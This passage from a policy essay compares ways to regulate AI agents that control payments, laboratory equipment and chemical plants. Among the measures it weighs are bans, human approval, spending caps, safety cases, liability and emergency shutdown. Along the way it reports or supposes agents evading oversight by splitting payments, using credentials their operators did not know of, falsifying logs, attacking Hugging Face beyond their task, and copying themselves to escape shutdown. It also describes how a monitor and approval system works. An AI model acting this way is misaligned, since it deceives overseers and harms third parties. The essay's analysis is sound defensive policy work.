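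Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't exclude any industry, but it sets extra requirements for high-risk uses. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in fields such as medicine, finance, credit and insurance, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* said in 2025 that the high-risk requirements apply to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. On that reading, a chatbot that gives customers financial advice needs a human reviewer, but a manufacturer's agent that pays suppliers does not.

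The developers enforce these rules themselves. Anthropic has a team that monitors use, and it can slow, suspend or end a customer's access, according to ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and users can appeal, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*. Little is publicly known about how often either company acts because a human reviewer was missing. A missing reviewer would be difficult to detect, since a developer can examine what a customer sends to the model but usually can't tell whether an employee read the answer before a payment went out.

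In a statement about its agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI criticised other AI laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work. OpenAI was defending its own contract, but the criticism seems right, and it applies equally to OpenAI's clause on critical infrastructure.

### The benefits a ban would give up

The simplest argument against a ban is that direct control is useful. QuEra's lasers need corrections much faster than a person could approve them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that robotic agents could remove poisons or work in hazardous industrial settings, which would keep people out of danger.

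Supporters of a ban can reply that an AI that only advises provides much of the same benefit when a decision can wait, and that the company that gains from an agent may not bear most of the risk. Suppose an agent saves a chemical plant $2 million a year, and an accident would cost $500 million, of which the owner would pay $100 million. As in the earlier reactor example, there is one dangerous event a year, and the agent defeats both the operator and the safety system in a share *c* of those events. The agent therefore adds about *c* accidents a year.

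- Counting everyone's losses, the agent is worth connecting only if 500*c* is less than 2, so *c* must be below 0.4%.
- Counting only the owner's losses, it is worth connecting if 100*c* is less than 2, so *c* can be as high as 2%.

If *c* is 1%, the owner gains $1 million a year on average while everyone else loses $4 million. A rational, self-interested owner would connect the agent, which is a good argument for regulation. Showing with 95% confidence that *c* is below 0.4% would also be expensive, because it would take about 750 simulated emergencies in a row without such a failure.

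But regulation can stop short of a ban. If the safety system has its own sensors and logic that the agent can't change, *c* should be close to zero, and a ban would give up $2 million a year for very little extra safety.

### The long record of conventional automation

Opponents of a ban can also point out that software has traded shares and run chemical processes for decades, mostly without disaster. But older autonomous systems followed known rules, which made them more predictable than language-model agents, according to an essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva for SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies peace and security. Agents can also cause harm through their interactions. In the essay's hypothetical example, several agents running an experiment on dangerous pathogens accidentally release them because they failed to coordinate safety procedures.

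The reply is persuasive, but predictability explains only part of the older systems' record. Knight Capital's code followed fixed rules and still caused huge losses, because no automatic limit stopped its orders. Older automation is acceptable largely because engineers surround it with limits and independent shutdowns. Its record therefore supports letting agents operate behind equally good safeguards, but not letting them replace those safeguards.

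### Drawing the line and keeping people behind it

SB 1011's broad definition of automated systems covered gas shut-off valves, but a narrow one could miss a script that an agent writes and a technician later runs. The best rule would probably name the forbidden connection instead of defining AI control in general. It might say that no language model, and no unreviewed code written by one, may change the settings of a safety instrumented system. This applies the reasoning behind the advice from CISA and its partners that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. The rule would not cover gas shut-off valves, and an inspector could check who and what has access to the settings.

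A ban might also shift the use of agents to less regulated operators or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. This risk varies by industry. A refinery can't easily move abroad, and inspectors know where it is. A trader can open an account with a less regulated cryptocurrency exchange in an afternoon and connect a downloaded model to it. Laboratories are in between, because a customer can send an experiment to a cloud laboratory in another country.

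A ban on connecting agents to these systems is therefore most likely to hold at chemical plants, where bystanders face much of the risk, and least likely to hold for individuals who trade with their own money. It also works whichever country the model comes from, whereas a ban on building such agents is easier to avoid because a country that stopped its own developers would still face agents built elsewhere.

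### An approver who only clicks

The most serious practical objection is that companies would comply by adding a person who approves everything, since most bans on direct control would allow an agent's action once a person had approved it. Professional testers supervising Claude Code refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person for all of an agent's actions.

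Even a careless approver provides some protection by slowing the agent down. Someone who clicks "approve" every 8 seconds lets through about 340 actions in 45 minutes, while Knight Capital's servers made 4 million trades in that time. But software can enforce a speed limit more cheaply than a person, who also gets tired.

There is also a legal reason to require a human decision. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators wrote their current rules assuming that people control the regulated activity. It is less clear who is responsible if an agent unexpectedly does something that would break the rules if an employee did it. Requiring a human decision seems to solve this because there is always an employee to hold responsible, but that is fair only if the employee had a real chance to prevent the harm. Regulators can instead hold the firm responsible whether or not anyone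 approved the action, as the FCA does.

A ban on direct control that still lets agents act with human approval might protect people very little unless companies had to test their approvers with planted errors. A ban with no exception for approval does not depend on approvers, but it makes sense only for actions that no agent needs to take, such as changing a plant's safety limits.

### Regulating access instead of intelligence

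People with very different politics agree that an agent's authority is a better target for rules than its intelligence. Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organisations on adopting AI, made this case in the progressive outlet Common Dreams in response to a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. He supports the bill's aims but argues that authority is easier to observe, because an agent either can or can't start a transaction. Developers could argue for years about whether a model has reached human-level performance. He wants Congress to require stricter controls as an agent's authority grows.

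Rivera (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission*, opposes new regulation in the conservative outlet Human Events, but says the important question is whether an agent's authority is properly controlled. Rivera wants companies to give each agent only the access its task requires and to require human approval for large payments. An agent that recommends a change at a utility, for example, shouldn't automatically have unrestricted power to make it. The disagreement is over whether these measures should be required by law or adopted voluntarily. The reactor example supports legal requirements where outsiders bear most of the loss, and Rivera's case is stronger where a company risks only its own money.

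Authority is harder to observe than Tsipursky suggests. Rivera cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. An inspector who read those organisations' lists of permissions would have misjudged what the agents could reach.

An agent's intelligence also affects how well limits on access work. Tsipursky describes an attack in which agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. A less capable agent with the same permissions might have failed. A regulator that sets rules by access would therefore have to recheck whether the barriers hold each time a company installs a more capable model.

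## Options short of a ban

Governments can restrict agents without banning direct control. They can require competent oversight, limit what an agent is able to do, demand evidence of safety in advance, or make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. Most companies would be subject to several of these rules at once, so it matters which rules still work when human oversight lapses.

### The oversight that EU law requires

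Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National regulators enforce these duties and can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

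Making overseers aware of automation bias is unlikely to help much on its own. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company could argue that a trained employee with a stop button is enough to comply.

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers regulated AI systems in general so that they wouldn't have to update the law for each new design. The legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

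| What the agent does | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Assesses whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |
| Pays a company's invoices or trades shares | No, unless it also does something on the high-risk list |
| Runs laboratory experiments | Usually not, unless it is part of certain medical devices |
| Serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes |
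| Controls a chemical reactor | Only if it is a safety component of certain regulated equipment |

The EU AI Act's high-risk list mainly protects individuals from unfair decisions and unsafe products. Article 14 therefore requires human oversight of an agent that rejects job applicants, but not of one that could empty a manufacturer's bank account. Investment firms' trading agents come under EU trading rules instead. These require order limits and a kill switch, which probably protect against fast errors better than an overseer would. Laboratories have no comparable substitute for Article 14, and the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, although a general-purpose model connected to a laboratory robot probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

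Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed that date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Regulators and companies need the extra time. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The technical standards that should turn Article 14 into detailed requirements were still drafts, and the standards bodies hoped to finish them by the end of the year.

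The Act may already rule out some agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet its requirements if the agent's behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers earlier applicants might rank people differently in June than it did when the supplier tested it in January. They also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning could learn to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly might learn to split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid waiting for approval.

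They advise suppliers to begin by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. An inspector could check that list against the agent's credentials in an afternoon.

### Approval for the actions that matter most

A company can also set permissions by consequence. The agent acts freely when a step is small and reversible, but a person has to approve large or irreversible ones. A simple comparison shows where approval is worth its cost:

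*chance that the action is harmful × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions, and each review costs $2 of the reviewer's time. Requiring approval saves money only if a harmful action would cost more than about $3,300. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as the testers supervising Claude Code did, that threshold rises to about $14,700. A harmful action that can be reversed costs only what it takes to undo it, so it will rarely reach either threshold.

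Lowering the threshold for human approval can reduce safety if the extra requests tire reviewers and they stop checking carefully. Regulators should set the thresholds where outsiders would bear much of the loss.

The company's own payment or laboratory software can enforce the thresholds. That software, not the agent, should determine whether an action is irreversible. Otherwise an agent that misunderstands an action could also exempt it from approval.

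The main weakness of this arrangement is that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. In a November 2026 paper, Hossain and colleagues distinguish between local and cumulative violations. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from the request. The paper also describes an agent that secretly copied raw invoice rows into a file for an auditor. Sending that file is a cumulative violation, and the request looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier.

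Approving consequences requires a reviewer to consider the combined result of the next step and the earlier ones, not just whether the next step is acceptable by itself. In the earlier laboratory freezer example, the request to defrost a supposedly empty spare freezer was acceptable by itself. A screen displaying the consequence would have shown the scientist that the freezer now held tubes a colleague had let the agent move there on Monday, and that defrosting it would thaw them.

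Somebody or something has to work out the consequence first. The system that Hossain and colleagues designed does this in four stages:

1. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs each action and its effects. It never relies on the agent's own description of what it did.
2. A tracker records where each file came from. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the fourth inherits the history of all three, even if the agent copied only one line.
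3. Before an important action, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restrictions. It classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete.
4. The reviewer sees the combined effect and the evidence for it. An approval covers only the exact action on the screen, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In a test with no human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When software blocked every action that the monitor classified as a violation or unknown, one agent's rate of carrying out unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. People who used the consequence screen still approved 24% of violations. The two tests were different, but the results suggest that the record of earlier steps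 may be more useful for blocking actions automatically than for informing human reviewers.

However, a reviewer won't see any consequence that the monitor misses, and may trust the screen more because it looks complete. The monitor can't follow steps that its recorder didn't capture, such as a telephone call. It also needs a restriction to compare the action with, and in the freezer example, probably nobody would have written down that the agent must not thaw samples, since no scientist would need to be told.

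### Limits that work without anyone watching

Other limits work even when a human reviewer is not alert. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which covers the data an agent may use, from action control, which covers what it may do and takes effect when it acts. A company needs both, because an agent that can read every invoice may not need permission to pay them.

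A spending cap is the simplest form of action control. It limits how fast a company can lose money, so the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices. With a cap of $5,000 a day, an agent that pays fraudsters could lose $110,000 in a month of 22 working days if the company checks its accounts monthly. Weekly checks would reduce this to $25,000.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do. The manufacturer could give its invoice agent a credential that works for one account, pays only approved suppliers and expires on Friday. An attacker who took over the agent still couldn't use it to pay a stranger or take out a loan. Nannini and colleagues argue for enforcing such restrictions outside the language model. Telling the model not to pay strangers is much weaker, because a hidden message in an email might override the instruction.

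Narrow credentials can also fail to restrict an agent if it finds others. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note that agents have already obtained and used credentials and accounts their operators didn't know about. A company that issues a narrow credential should also search for old passwords in the files the agent can read.

Delaying an agent's actions gives people or software time to catch a mistake. For example, a company could hold every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours while it contacts the supplier. Since 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

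A delay helps only if someone can see that something is wrong. The Citigroup trader discovered the mistaken order because the bank's position was changing quickly on a risk screen. If the orders had waited 15 minutes before trading, the position would not have changed and the trader might not have looked again. To be useful, a delay has to come with a clear notice of what is about to happen, sent to someone who would recognise a mistake.

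An automatic stop, such as a broker's order limit or a plant's safety instrumented system, does not need a person to notice a problem or decide to intervene. It has to be separate from the agent, and stopping has to leave the controlled system in a safe state.

Regulators can enforce all these limits fairly cheaply because an inspector can test them, for instance by having an agent attempt a payment above its cap. The limits fail mainly when someone sets them badly, or raises them and forgets to lower them. They also can't prevent harm from actions they allow, such as the $18,400 payment to a fraudster.

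### Licences and safety cases

To get a licence, a company must show that an agent is safe before using it. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the chemical reactor, the company might argue that the agent won't make accidents more frequent than once in 1,000 years. It could support this with proof that the agent can't change the safety system, results from simulated faults, and records of how well operators manage without the agent.

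Chemical regulators already know how to assess such arguments. In Britain and the EU, operators of the largest chemical sites must give the authorities a safety report showing that they have identified their major hazards and taken the necessary measures. Operators must review the report before making significant changes. A regulator could require it to cover any agent with access to the controls, without a new licensing system.

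Two American proposals would apply a similar idea to AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

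A plant that uses a licensed model still needs its own safety case, because licensing and the safety case cover different risks. The developer doesn't know whether a customer will let the model recalibrate a reactor's sensors, and the customer can't examine how the developer trained the model. Government approval of the model therefore shows very little about whether a particular plant's reactor is safe.

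Safety cases are also expensive to keep up to date. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 tests, so a plant whose supplier changed the model every month would need almost 3,600 tests a year to repeat them for each version. Plants would have a strong incentive to classify new versions as minor changes that needed no new tests, and inspectors would need enough expertise to challenge that classification. The expense may be reasonable for a refinery, but requiring a licence for every person who connects an agent to a brokerage account would be unworkable.

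### Identifying agents and recording what they do

Investigators can't hold anyone responsible for an agent's actions if they don't know whose agent it was. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, wants policymakers to require systems for tracing agents' actions before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. An agent could carry a digital identifier linked to a responsible company or person, like a vehicle's number plate. Banks, exchanges and cloud laboratories could enforce this by refusing requests from unidentified agents, although this check would miss agents that log in with a person's password.

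An identifier is most useful with a log of what the user asked for, what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved each step. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for harm that emerges slowly, such as a pattern of biased lending.

An agent must not be able to edit the log of its actions. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent breaks into hundreds of organisations over several weeks while giving its operator false logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A bank's record of payments or a laboratory's record of instrument commands would be harder to falsify, because it comes from the system that carried out the action.

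Logs don't stop an action, and nobody can read all of them. They help most when something else, such as a supplier's complaint or a fire, has already shown where to look.

### Reporting incidents

If companies report failures, others can fix the same weakness before it causes harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limitations and could leave serious incidents unreported unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose. Its examples include the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on an OpenAI model, a May 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

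Regulators would rarely hear about successful interventions, partly because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires that serious harm has occurred. If an engineer notices an agent opening the wrong valve and closes it in time, the company may have nothing to report. In American aviation, pilots and others have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, with some protection from penalties. A similar system for agents would be a partial remedy, and could show which warnings and screens help people intervene.

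Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed, and they may prefer not to notice harm to outsiders. The SAFE AI Act would make incident reporting mandatory and set civil penalties for violations, according to its sponsors' summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Penalties might deter a company from hiding an incident it knows about, but giving victims a right to report incidents themselves would do more to address those the company has missed.

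### Who pays for the harm

If an agent wrongly reduces a reactor's cooling and the resulting fire injures people nearby, the victims can sue the plant's owner, but the owner may not be able to pay. To win a negligence claim against the model's developer, they would usually have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the fire. The evidence would be in the developer's records. The developer could respond that the owner chose to connect the agent, and the owner could argue that it could not have predicted the failure.

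Two articles on the law and policy site Just Security find current liability rules inadequate. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies essential gaps in liability for harm caused by agents, especially the liability of model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

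Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan observes that the law is based on a simple chain in which a developer builds the system, a business deploys it and a user directs it. If the plant's agent had relied on a false temperature report from a maintenance contractor's agent, the chain would be much harder to follow.

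The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The neighbours would no longer depend entirely on the owner's ability to pay. But the parties would probably argue over whether an action was "unintended". If the owner told the agent to save energy and a faulty sensor read too low, the agent arguably did what the owner intended but relied on bad information. The same could be said of an agent that pays a convincing fraudster.

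Other proposals would expand AI developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so a developer presumably couldn't escape liability just by showing that an employee had clicked "approve".

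The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the parliament's centre were divided in October over new liability rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective, but they don't have to prove negligence. People injured in the reactor fire might use the directive, but the manufacturer that paid a fraudster could not, because it doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses.

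Legal scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who thinks existing tort law, the law of compensation for harm, needs only targeted refinements. He argues that AI causes distinctive problems only when systems are complex or benefit third parties. His view seems plausible for a misdirected payment, where a contract can settle who pays, but it is less reassuring for a reactor, where the system is complex and the victims have no contract with anyone involved.

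Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after harm occurs is inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, and that regulation to prevent harm is urgently needed. Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, but a developer that expects a victim's lawyers to read its safety research has a reason to do less of it.

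Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. The agent described earlier saves a plant $2 million a year but adds a 1% annual chance of a $500 million accident. An owner who had to pay for all the damage would lose an average of $5 million a year and would leave the agent disconnected. If the owner had assets of only $150 million, its average loss would be $1.5 million a year, and connecting the agent would still look profitable. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could correct this, because the premium would rise by at least about $5 million a year. An insurer with that much at stake might also inspect the plant more carefully than a regulator would.

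### Shutting an agent down in an emergency

A government might want to stop an agent that its operator can no longer control. Colgan and colleagues examined whether American officials could do this by cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could act swiftly within the law. They place power cuts last in a sequence of six responses:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
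|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the agent | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Revoke credentials or disconnect the agent | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
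| Force others to cut the network connections | Internet and data-centre companies | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the computers running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous agent running in a known place. In the scenario with the false logs, a mid-sized firm has adapted a licensed model and runs it in rented data-centre space, and the original developer can't switch it off. The agent has broken into utilities and hospitals and is extracting money from its victims. If the companies involved won't act, the realistic way to shut it down is through the courts. Even a successful order to the utility might achieve little, because on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in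 two recent events. Officials could also fail to find the right building. Cutting the power probably wouldn't work at all if the agent could copy itself elsewhere before anyone could issue the order.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to order a halt almost as soon as it became law, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That would settle who makes the decision, but Colgan and colleagues had complained in October that policy proposals concentrated on that question and neglected how anyone would carry the decision out. An order to halt would do little good if the developer receiving it had no control over the copy causing harm.

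Banks, laboratories and plants have the better option of cutting the agent's connection to their own systems, which they can do without finding out where the agent runs. A bank can revoke the agent's credentials, and a plant can unplug a network cable if its staff have practised running the plant without the agent. These steps would not protect the agent's other victims, so governments still need a workable plan for stopping the agent itself.

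### How the options compare

The ban in this comparison forbids a particular connection, such as one between an agent and a plant's safety settings, with no exception for human approval. The ratings are rough judgements because companies and regulators have little experience applying most of these options to agents.

| Option | Speed of protection | Dependence on human attention | Cost | Enforceability | Finance | Laboratories | Plants |
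|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a connection | Immediate | Very low | High if the agent would be useful there | Good at fixed sites, poor for individuals | Poor, except for changes to limits | Fair | Good for safety systems |
| Required oversight | As slow as the overseer | Very high | Rises with the number of actions | Poor without planted errors | Fair for slow decisions | Good before a run | Poor in fast emergencies |
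| Permission by consequence | Before the action | Moderate | Moderate | Fair | Good for payments | Good | Fair for planned changes |
| Caps, credentials, delays and automatic stops | Immediate | Low once someone has set them | Low to moderate | Good, because inspectors can test them | Good | Good | Good, if separate from the agent |
| Licence with a safety case | Before use begins | Low from day to day | High | Good if the regulator has experts | Poor for individuals, fair for firms | Fair for dangerous work | Good |
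| Identification, logs and incident reports | After the action | Low until someone investigates | Low to moderate | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Liability | After the harm, though it may deter | Low | Low without an accident, apart from insurance | Slow, and needs a defendant who can pay | Good for customers' losses | Fair | Good with compulsory insurance |
| Emergency shutdown | Fast for credentials, slow for a data centre's power | High, because someone must decide | High if it stops other services | Good for credentials, poor for power | Good | Good between runs | Good only with a safe fallback |
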